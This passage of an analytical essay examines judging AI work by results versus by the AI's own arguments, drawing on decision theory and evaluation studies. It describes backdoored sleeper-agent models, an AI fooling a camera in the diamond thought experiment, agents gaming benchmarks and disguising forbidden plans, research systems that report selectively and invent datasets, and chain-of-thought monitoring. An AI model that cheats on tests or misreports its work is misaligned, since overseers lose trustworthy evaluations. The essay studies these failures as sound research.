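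Training that makes a model more honest might also make it less capable, so the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. But with only 200 or 300 questions per test, this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed it, even though instruction-following scores fell under every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the methods had no real effect and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The real odds are less extreme, because the runs shared test questions and some of them started from the same model, but the damage was probably real. The tests also could not have shown damage to abilities they didn't cover, such as translation.

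A failure that needs a rare trigger is even harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The usual safety training didn't remove the behavior. The researchers planted this flaw, so their experiment shows that a flaw can go unnoticed, but not how often one arises by accident.

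More trials help only if some of them contain the trigger, and some faults have no trials at all. Chen and colleagues point out that a fault may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They also expect some faults to appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. People watch the vault through a camera and train the AI to take actions that lead to footage of the diamond in its place. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks exactly as it should, so a judge who relies on it approves.

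More training of the same kind won't help, because the AI earns the same reward for showing a convincing picture of the diamond as for keeping it safe. Extra cameras make the deception harder, but an AI that can fool all of them still earns the full reward.

The AI may know that the diamond has gone, because it may have to represent the thief, the theft and the screen to predict what the camera will show. People could train it to answer questions about the diamond and mark its answers against the footage. But it could earn full marks either by reporting what it knows or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and then the people marking them are misled too.

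METR encountered a much simpler version of this problem in its 2025 study. In several runs, the agent found the original human fix on the internet, so passing the tests did not show that it could write a solution itself. The score did not reveal this, but METR's staff noticed it when they read through the agent's work, and METR excluded those runs from the results.

### Luck

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge other people's decisions. In one case, a man of 55 had chest pains that kept him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Some descriptions ended with a successful operation and others with the man's death.

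The students knew everything the doctor had known, so learning the outcome gave them no more evidence of whether the decision was wise. They still rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived. The students whom the researchers asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their ratings, but it did.

An outcome-only judge, by contrast, doesn't know the odds the doctor faced, so the outcome is real evidence. But a single good outcome is weak evidence. If 92% of a careful surgeon's patients survive an operation and 80% of a reckless one's do, one survival multiplies the odds that the surgeon is careful by only 0.92/0.80, or 1.15.

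Luck distorts results more when someone picks the best of many. Chen and colleagues warn that each of their winning scores is probably too high because it is the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods were tested with a random error of 2 points (one standard deviation), the top score would on average be about 5 points too high.

### What selection leaves behind

Choosing work by its score also changes which flaws remain. If 200 of 1,000 programs have a flaw that the tests can detect and another 50 have a flaw that they can't, one flawed program in five has an undetectable flaw. After the tests remove the 200, every remaining flawed program has an undetectable flaw, so the kinds of mistakes the tests usually find are the wrong basis for estimating the remaining danger.

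The number of hidden flaws hasn't grown in this example. It does grow when the flaw itself helps to earn a good score. Let an AI cheat in 5% of its attempts at a hard task, and let 90% of the cheating attempts pass the tests but only 10% of the honest ones. If each round of training keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them, the odds of cheating become nine times as large every round:

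odds of cheating after k rounds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 9<sup>k</sup>.

The share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 5% to 32% after one round and 81% after two. It would stay at 5% on an easy task, where honest work passes as often as cheating, while on an impossible task every passing attempt involves cheating.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about AI that does safety research. If training rewards what humans approve, the AI learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the remaining mistakes are the ones they tend to miss. Reviewers may also look in the wrong places, since an AI's mistakes can be unlike a person's. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. An AI can also produce so much research that people have to review it in a hurry.

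This is a good argument about which errors will survive, but it doesn't show how many there will be. A better researcher makes fewer errors of every kind, which could outweigh the effect of selection. The argument is strongest for shortcuts that raise the score. Mang and colleagues found some evidence of this in mathematics, where miracle steps became 71% rarer once they rewarded the reasoning and not just the answer. The dosing program's confusion of pounds and kilograms never helped the program pass anything, so selection would leave flaws like that about as common as before.

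Chen and colleagues' agents spent up to 48 hours trying to raise their score, which gave them plenty of opportunity to game it. An AI monitor later reviewed the records and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had only re-run the same method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10, the agent had written training data that copied the format of a test, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan (a few of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating). One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no cheating attempt became the method that the researchers reported.

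That low rate is poor evidence for judging by results alone, because the researchers used other safeguards too. Before any method got a score, one AI monitor read its code and another compared the code with the agent's written description. The agents also never saw the test questions. The 39 cases are only those the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to escape notice.

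### Would better tests catch these flaws?

Better tests would be enough to catch several of these flaws, and OpenAI reports that mistakes in evaluations are easier to find now than they were a short time ago. But some tests are useful only to someone who already suspects the flaw.

| Flaw | A test that can catch it | What the tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The same test again, on new cases | Very little |
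| A program fitted to its tests | New tests that the AI has not seen | What the program will face in use |
| Invalid reasoning in mathematics | A formal proof | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| An altered measurement | A second measurement that the AI can't reach | What the AI can reach |
| Unmeasured harm | A measurement of that harm | That the harm is possible |
| A rare trigger | A case that contains the trigger | What the trigger might be |

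*OpenFrontiers* shows that a well-designed grader can rule out invalid reasoning and make tampering very difficult. An AI has to submit its proof in Lean, and the grader rejects any proof that adds its own axioms or leaves a gap. It then checks that the AI has proved the original statement and not an altered one. A second, independent program repeats the check without loading any files that the AI might have written, and the proof counts only if both programs accept it. If an AI proves the opposite of the expected answer, people review the problem, since the mistake may be theirs.

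Using several tests also helps. The gains made by Chen and colleagues' agents carried over to other tests when the agents worked to improve their scores on three to five benchmarks that measured the same fault in different ways, but not when they worked on a single benchmark.

But no number of extra tests would expose the dosing program's flaw if they all used weights in kilograms. A tester who suspected the units could check them by weighing just one child from the old clinic.

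Experiments on marking proofs suggest roughly how much it helps an evaluator to know where to look. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had AI models mark proofs from 0 to 7 and compared their marks with experts' marks. With no help, o3 was off by 1.68 points on average, and it gave the weakest proofs 1.7 points too many. Giving it a correct solution for comparison reduced the average error to 1.33. Giving it a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the gaps that lose them, reduced the error to 1.07, and giving it both reduced the error to 0.96.

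The scheme may have helped more than the solution because it shows where a proof is likely to go wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues likewise found that a correct solution barely helped AI judges decide whether a proof was valid. But the experts in Ma and colleagues' study had used the same marking scheme, so some of the improvement may come only from marking by the same rules as the experts.

AI graders still have trouble with subtle errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) prepared 48 olympiad solutions by planting errors in correct proofs. Experts' marks agreed more closely with each other than with those of any of the 20 models.

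People overlook errors as well. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' judges disagreed about a proof, it was usually because one of them had missed a mistake, so clearer instructions couldn't help. The judges said that a short summary by o4-mini, which pointed out possible gaps in the proof, made them faster and more accurate, although the model gave no verdict and they still had to check each gap themselves.

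## What an argument adds to the result

The o4-mini summaries given to Dekoninck and colleagues' judges contained nothing that wasn't already in the proofs, so they only saved the judges some searching. An argument can also include a fact that is missing from the work. A judge who refuses to hear arguments can still find what a summary would have pointed out by examining the work more closely, but can't find the missing fact there.

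### Missing facts and missed flaws

The two losses differ in whether a judge with unlimited time would find the flaw by studying what they have already been shown. If so, the argument would only have shortened the search; if not, it would have given them new information.

At the hospital, the AI's remark that the code assumes kilograms both provides information and directs attention. Someone judging only by outcomes couldn't learn about this assumption from a clean incident log. A pharmacist could find it in the code, because one of several thousand lines multiplies the recorded weight by a dose per kilogram. On reaching that line, the pharmacist might remember the old clinic and see the problem. But most people would have started skimming long before then, and the AI's explanation shows them where to look.

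The code also doesn't show how many versions the AI tried. Suppose it wrote 40, ran them all on the same 500 records and handed over the one with the fewest errors. That version's score is probably too high, for the same reason that the best of Chen and colleagues' 150 methods probably scored too high.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found selective reporting in two open-source systems that do machine-learning research and write papers about it. When choosing what to report, both systems favored experiments that had done well on the test data, even if the results on other data were weak. The researchers then asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including selective reporting. Given only the finished paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right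 74% of the time. For selective reporting alone, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

Luo and colleagues found that both systems in this experiment sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one they had been given, without mentioning it in the paper. The paper was also the AI's own argument for its findings. So the experiment is good evidence that a finished product can lack information a judge needs, but it also shows that hearing the AI's argument may not supply that information.

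### Why free evidence should never hurt

Philosophers have long asked why anyone should prefer to decide with more evidence. In 1957, A. J. Ayer imagined a bettor who calculates a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, then recalculates them from everything known about the race. Ayer asked why the second calculation is a better guide if both are correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered with a proof in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners of that proof, including a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

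By Good's theorem, a rational person who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. They expect to do better if some possible result would change their choice.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let P(E<sub>k</sub>) be the probability that the observation gives result E<sub>k</sub>, and let V(A<sub>j</sub> | E<sub>k</sub>) be the expected value of act A<sub>j</sub> given that result. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick a single act for all the possible results, and can expect at best

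max<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> P(E<sub>k</sub>) · V(A<sub>j</sub> | E<sub>k</sub>).

Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result, and expects

Σ<sub>k</sub> P(E<sub>k</sub>) · max<sub>j</sub> V(A<sub>j</sub> | E<sub>k</sub>).

Looking before choosing can't lower the expected value of the choice, because a person who has looked can still do what they would have done anyway. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or choose the best regime for each state. The second policy does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well overall.

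Suppose the hospital gains 10 units of value by approving a sound program, loses 30 by approving a flawed one, and gets 0 by rejecting. If there is a 20% chance that the program is flawed, the expected value of approving it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Suppose also that reading the explanation would expose a flaw half the time and never raise a false alarm. The hospital would then have a 10% chance of finding a flaw and rejecting the program. It would approve the program otherwise, so reading the explanation would raise the expected value from 2 to 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 5.

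An ideal judge would therefore have no reason to refuse an argument that took no time or effort to hear. Any case for keeping the AI's arguments from judges has to depend on the theorem's premises failing, and real judges don't meet most of them.

### Where real judges differ

Reading has to be free, which for Ahmed and Salow means taking no time and losing no opportunities, as well as costing no money. An AI can write explanations much faster than a pharmacist can read them.

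Looking also mustn't affect the things the decision depends on. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a person who can look out of the window before choosing between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the person to look, or $2 in the white box if she didn't. The person thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Someone who doesn't look takes the white box and expects $1. Someone who looks becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it and takes the black box, which before looking was worth only 50 cents on average. This calculation assumes causal decision theory, in which people should consider only what their acts cause. Similarly, an AI that expects the judge to read its explanation might choose a design that is easy to defend over one that works better.

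Finally, the judge has to draw the right conclusions from the evidence and know in advance that they will. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, Geanakoplos (2021) studies people who take signals at face value and don't notice when something fails to happen. One of his examples, retold below with programs, shows that even true statements can leave such a person worse off.

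Out of every seven programs, three are sound, two use the wrong units and two round the doses wrongly. The hospital gains 1 by approving a sound program and loses 1 by approving a flawed one. With no further evidence, it should reject them all, since most are flawed. An AI that never lies then lists what is right with each program. It says only that the rounding is correct if the units are wrong, only that the units are correct if the rounding is wrong, and both if the program is sound.

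A judge who hears that the rounding is correct rules out the two programs with bad rounding. That leaves three sound programs and two with the wrong units, so the judge approves. The judge also approves, for the same reason, when the AI vouches only for the units. As a result, the judge approves all seven programs, with an average loss of 1/7 per program, although everything the AI said was true. A judge who noticed the omissions would approve only the three sound ones.

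Geanakoplos also works out when people who reason this way can't expect to lose by looking at the evidence. For example, someone might accept a claim on seeing a proof but conclude nothing when no proof appears. They waste some evidence, but looking is still safe for them. This is reassuring about judges who listen to an AI only when it offers something they can fully check, such as the factors of a number.

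Ahmed and Salow describe a different failure, in which the observer gets true but imprecise information. A clock has 60 unmarked positions, and a quick glance reveals the hand's position only to within one step either way. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so they think "even" has a two-thirds chance and buy the losing bet. The same thing happens at every position, so the observer would have done better not to look. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers dispute whether glances work like this. But someone who finishes a long technical argument with only a rough idea of what it established may have a similar problem.

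### The case for not listening

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (reposted in 2019), defends people who refuse to be persuaded by arguments they can't assess. As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what the professors said.

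Alexander justifies this with Bayes' rule, which in this case says:

new odds that the claim is true = old odds × P(argument convinces me | claim is true) / P(argument convinces me | claim is false).

If arguments for false claims are just as convincing as arguments for true ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds shouldn't change. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an ideal reasoner would neither gain nor lose anything by hearing such an argument. It does harm only when listeners are persuaded by it anyway.

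Most listeners are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a judge finds 90% of the arguments for sound programs convincing, and 60% of those for flawed ones. The fraction is then 1.5, so a judge who starts out 50% sure that the program is sound should be 60% sure after hearing a convincing argument. A judge who treats the fraction as 15 will instead be 94% sure. This judge would do better to ignore how convincing the argument is, and better still to use the correct fraction.

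Alexander's reasoning is also limited to how convincing an argument is. The pharmacist can check the remark about kilograms against the code and the clinic's records, so it doesn't need to be convincing. Even a judge with no talent for evaluating arguments can use an argument as a list of things to check.

In the essay, Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most matters, and makes an exception mainly for notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He also thinks that only people who never learn to distrust arguments can discover that a basic belief is wrong, although they are more likely to become cranks or terrorists.

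In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people can know an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and they can't find the mistake. Lacking expertise can even help, because novices should expect a clever bad argument to look flawless to them, so their failure to find a flaw is little evidence that the argument is sound. Fantl thinks people who know that an argument is misleading shouldn't let it reduce their confidence, and sometimes shouldn't engage with it at all.

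One objection is that this seems to reward ignorance. An expert who couldn't find the flaw would have to reconsider, while a novice could stay confident only because they never studied the subject. A simpler difficulty for a judge of AI work is that Fantl's advice is for people who already know the answer. A nurse who has just weighed a child at 20 kilograms can ignore any argument that the dose for 44 kilograms is correct. But someone deciding whether to approve the whole program usually doesn't know whether it is sound.

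McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that engaging with an argument can be fruitful even for someone who doesn't intend to be persuaded. McCormick is writing about conversations with people who hold false beliefs, but a judge could read an AI's explanation the same way, looking for possible flaws and giving no weight to the AI's claim that the work is good. This is hard to do, because readers may be persuaded even after deciding not to be.

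### How much the reasoning can reveal

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of what a judge can learn from a model's chain of thought. As before, X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and O is the output. Y is the property the judge cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. One judge sees only the prompt, another sees the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output, and a third sees the prompt and the output.

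The uplift, δ, is the difference in accuracy between the best possible judge who reads the prompt and the reasoning and the best possible judge who reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X)),

where I(Y;Z|X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y once the prompt is known. The lower limit follows from the same fact as Good's theorem, that an average of maxima is never less than the maximum of the average. The upper limit is useful when the reasoning reveals little. If it carries 0.02 nats of information about the fault (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then reading it can raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

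A judge needs a lot of information from the reasoning to be highly accurate. Anwar and colleagues calculate that if yes and no are equally likely given the prompt, a judge needs at least 0.12 bits from the reasoning to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

The information also has to be relevant to what the evaluator is judging. A chain of thought can contain a lot of information about the output and still not help. For example, the AI's notes on the dosing program could include its programming language, layout and function names but nothing about units.

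Real judges do worse than the best possible judge, and the analysis divides their error into two parts. The "information gap" is a failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will produce. The "elicitation error" is a failure to recognize the fault even when the judge knows the output. Suppose the AI writes in its notes, "pass the weight field straight through". A judge who doesn't realize that the program will therefore skip the conversion has an information gap, while one who realizes this but sees no harm in it makes an elicitation error. If ε is the sum of the two errors, measured in nats, the judge's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below that of the best possible judge.

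Anwar and colleagues expect the second kind of error to matter more for today's models, which aren't good at hiding their reasoning in a private code. If a model did learn to do this, the best judge might be a copy of the same model, which would have no information gap but could still fail to recognize the fault.

### Who needs to read the reasoning

All of this relies on Anwar and colleagues' assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. A judge who sees both therefore loses no information by not reading the reasoning. An ideal judge who reads the reasoning instead of the output can do no better and may do worse. In their example, a chain of thought describes a correct algorithm, but the finished code crashes because of a detail the model decided later. Reading the reasoning as well as the output can help only judges with limited time or ability, by saving them a search.

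The assumption suits questions like whether a program contains the stored answers to its tests, since the answers are either in the code or not. It doesn't suit the question of how many versions the AI tried, or whether it reached a correct answer by luck. It can also fail when an AI looks things up while it works. If the AI opened the old clinic's records and wrote in its notes that some weights seemed to be in pounds, that fact might not appear in the prompt or the program. Anwar and colleagues doubt that their model applies when the judge wants to know about the process of computation or the AI itself.

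The usual measure of information is misleading for limited judges because it doesn't account for the effort of working things out. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, so telling someone that they are 83 and 97 adds no information by that measure, though it saves them a calculation. An appendix to the paper therefore uses a measure of "usable" information, defined as how much a text improves the predictions of the best judge in some limited class, such as judges built from a particular language model. Reasoning can contain more usable information than the output, even though an ideal judge would prefer the output.

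The appendix then gives a condition under which a real judge who reads the reasoning beats a real judge who reads the output. Let U<sub>Z</sub> and U<sub>O</sub> be the usable information in the reasoning and the output, and let d<sub>Z</sub> and d<sub>O</sub> be how far each judge falls short of the best in its class. The condition is that U<sub>Z</sub> − U<sub>O</sub> must be at least d<sub>Z</sub> + d<sub>O</sub> plus the desired advantage. This is sufficient, but stricter than necessary. The proof itself shows that the exact advantage is

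(U<sub>Z</sub> − U<sub>O</sub>) + d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>Z</sub>.

The output reader's shortcomings help the judge who reads the reasoning, but the stated condition counts them against that judge. Suppose, in nats, that U<sub>Z</sub> is 0.30, U<sub>O</sub> is 0.25, d<sub>Z</sub> is 0.02 and d<sub>O</sub> is 0.10. The difference in usable information is 0.05, below the 0.12 that the condition requires, but the judge who reads the reasoning still does better by 0.13. Reading the reasoning can therefore help more often than the appendix implies.

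### When persuasion cancels the gain

An argument can expose flaws, but it can also lead the judge to drop correct suspicions. One calculation can include both effects. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 programs are flawed. A test catches 120 of the flawed programs (60%) and passes the other 80 along with all 800 sound ones, so 9.1% of the 880 programs that pass are flawed.

Now the judge also reads the AI's argument for each program. This exposes 56 of the 80 flaws that the test missed, or 70%. The judge accepts 824 programs, of which 24 are flawed, so the flawed share falls to 2.9%.

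But the argument may also persuade the judge that some of the test's alarms were mistaken. All 120 alarms were correct, so each one the judge dismisses lets in a flawed program. Dismissing 56 of them, or about 47%, would erase the gain and return the judge to accepting 80 flawed programs out of 880.

In general, if the test catches a share c of the flaws and the argument exposes a share e of the rest, the gain disappears when the argument talks the judge out of a share

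t = e(1 − c)/c

of the correct alarms. The share of programs that are flawed at the start doesn't matter. The quality of the test matters a lot, as the table shows for an argument that exposes 70% of the missed flaws.

| Flaws the test catches | Flawed share of accepted work, test only | With an argument that overturns no alarms | Share of alarms overturned that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
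| 30% | 14.9% | 5.0% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 60% | 9.1% | 2.9% | 47% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 7.8% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The judge gains more from hearing the argument when the test is poor, because the judge then has much to learn from it and few correct alarms to lose. If the test is excellent, talking the judge out of one alarm in a hundred would do more harm than the argument's disclosures do good.

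The calculation assumes that the test never flags sound programs. Real tests do, and an argument is useful when it convinces the judge to dismiss a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that the argument never makes the judge reject a sound program and that all flaws are equally harmful. If the argument leads the judge to dismiss alarms about fatal overdoses but exposes only small rounding errors, the gain disappears much sooner.

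The 70% is probably the most doubtful figure. The AI may miss the same flaws that a test misses, in which case it won't mention them in its argument. The two rates may also change together, since an AI that learns to get its work accepted could learn to disclose fewer flaws and argue more persuasively.

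## Hearing only the AI's own case

Cai and colleagues showed AI judges the same answers with and without an AI's explanation, to measure how the explanation affects the judges when nobody argues against it.

### The same answers, with and without reasons

Each of the 14 judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. They rated the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and the researchers counted either "incorrect" rating as a rejection. The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. The model GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right.

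Only the text shown with the answer varied. In some judgments, it was a plain explanation of 80 to 100 words that gave ordinary reasons for the answer. In others, it was the chain of thought GPT-5.4 mini had written with the answer, or a version of that reasoning rewritten to persuade, using one of 41 techniques such as compliments, time pressure and threats.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
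|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Filler that gave no specific reasons | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The last two rows are controls. The filler made the judges slightly stricter, so they weren't simply favoring answers that came with more text. They also rejected most answers whose reasoning belonged to another question, so the content of the text mattered. They became lenient only when the text gave specific reasons for the answer they were judging.

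The persuasive techniques worked no better than plain explanations. Three AI raters scored how rhetorical each technique's explanations were, and these scores did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges let through. Removing flattery and threats from an AI's explanations would therefore probably not solve the problem.

Judges changed even their confident verdicts. When shown a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect, compared with 10% when shown filler.

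Most of these judges were weak. They could answer only 52% of the questions correctly on their own, and the researchers had set the commercial models to reason as little as possible. But the effect remained on a set of easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own. Persuasive explanations reduced how often they rejected deliberately wrong answers to these questions from 84% to 77%. When six of the judges reasoned step by step before giving their verdicts, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers.

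### More lenient or better informed?

The explanations made judges accept more answers, both right and wrong. Judges who had learned something from the explanations would have accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from their skill. In this theory, each answer gives the judge an impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for right and wrong answers overlap. The judge accepts every answer that looks better than some threshold.

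Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages, so a lenient judge has a negative c. If W is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and R is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)],

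where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain ones. A judge with a d′ of 0.54 who saw one right and one wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 65% of the time. The criterion, c, changes much more, falling from −0.46 to −0.84. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and averaged the results, plain explanations lowered c by 0.39 and raised d′ by 0.04. The change in c was much too large to be chance, but the change in d′ could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.26.

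Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges accepted almost as many additional right answers as additional wrong ones. A developer who tracked only that figure would hardly have noticed the change.

If explanations only lower the judge's threshold for calling an answer correct, a developer who knows by how much can raise it again, for instance by accepting only answers the judge calls definitely correct. That would undo most of the harm, but the judge would still have gained nothing from listening to the explanations.

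### Judges that resisted, and remedies

Two of the 14 judges rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain explanations, but filler had about the same effect, so the model seems to have largely ignored their content. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer right answers, so it improved on both counts. But filler also made it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on a second set of images, explanations led it to accept slightly more wrong answers.

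Ignoring explanations also has drawbacks. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out that a court must not simply side with the better advocate, but it must be open to persuasion, since a hearing is pointless if nothing said there can change the verdict. They cite earlier findings that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, which could mean that these models judge arguments better or that they give arguments less weight.

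Cai and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the instructions of ten judges. These judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 24.4% when they saw a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the second figure to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might be biasing or persuasive raised it by less than one point, and asking for a summary of the explanation didn't help.

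On average, the best instruction moved the criterion only about a third of the way back. It worked very well for one judge, Gemma 3-12B, which rejected slightly more wrong answers than it had without explanations. Another judge became slightly more lenient, so a developer would have to test such an instruction on the model they meant to use.

Warnings may work better on people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice which said, among other things, that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

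### When insulation is worth its cost

A lenient judge does harm only if the additional wrong answers cost more than the additional right answers are worth. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, plain explanations raised false acceptances by 12.7 points and lowered false rejections by 10.7 points. Let q be the share of answers that are wrong, A the cost of a false acceptance and B the cost of a false rejection. Insulation does better when

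q × 0.127 × A > (1 − q) × 0.107 × B, or A/B > 0.84 (1 − q)/q.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Insulation wins if a false acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 times a false rejection |
| 20% | 3.4 times |
| 10% | 7.6 times |
| 1% | 83 times |

If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, hearing the explanations makes the judge accept about 13 more wrong answers, but also 96 more right ones. When wrong answers are rarer, a larger share of the judge's suspicions are mistaken, so the judge gains more from being persuaded to drop them.

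In the earlier calculation about the dosing program, a false acceptance was three times as bad for the hospital as a false rejection, and the chance of a flaw was 20%. The ratio of 3 is just below the threshold of 3.4, so a hospital whose judge behaved like the average one here should let the judge hear the AI's case. If a false acceptance were 30 times as bad, because the errors killed patients, the hospital should keep the judge from hearing it.

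The factor of 0.84 applies to the average across 14 judges on questions about images. For GPT-5.6 Luna, plain explanations reduced both kinds of error on the main questions, so hearing them would be better there regardless of which kind of error matters more.

The experiment's design also favored insulation. GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to explain why its answer was right, and the judge could already see the image, so the explanations had little chance to disclose a flaw or supply a missing fact the way the dosing program's remark about kilograms did. A developer can use the threshold to decide what to do about an AI that only ever defends its work, but it would be too pessimistic for an AI that volunteers its doubts.

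### People who hear an explanation

In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training a model with human feedback could make its errors harder for people to spot. But this training changes both the model's answers and its arguments. Several studies from 2026 separate the two by showing people much the same answers with different explanations.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a few facts whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and most also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy didn't clearly change. Their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on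 right ones, which resembles the result for AI judges. People agreed with the AI less often when its explanation was extremely persuasive than when it was neutral, perhaps because they distrusted the exaggerated language.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were right. An explanation in favor of the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. The results don't quite support this, since acceptance rose more for right answers. But each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so differences of several points could easily be chance.

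People can miss an AI's errors even when they have time to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers first saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They got 74% right, or 73% when the AI had also suggested what to look up, but would have got 75% by accepting every AI answer.

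People became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for half of the wrong answers and for none of the right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should then be 86% confident, and will sometimes be wrong. Everyone in the study saw the AI's answer before starting their research, so the study can't show how much better they would have searched without seeing it.

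The participants' comments suggest that some searched badly. One reasoned that the AI was probably right because the research it had recommended agreed with its answer. Experts looked at the research questions the AI had suggested for its wrong answers and thought that, on average, only 39% would lead a non-expert toward the truth.

### An AI that argues for whatever it is told to

In those studies, the AI was defending its own answer. Other experiments tell the AI which side to take, to find out whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. (Experiments on debate often use such an adviser as their baseline.)

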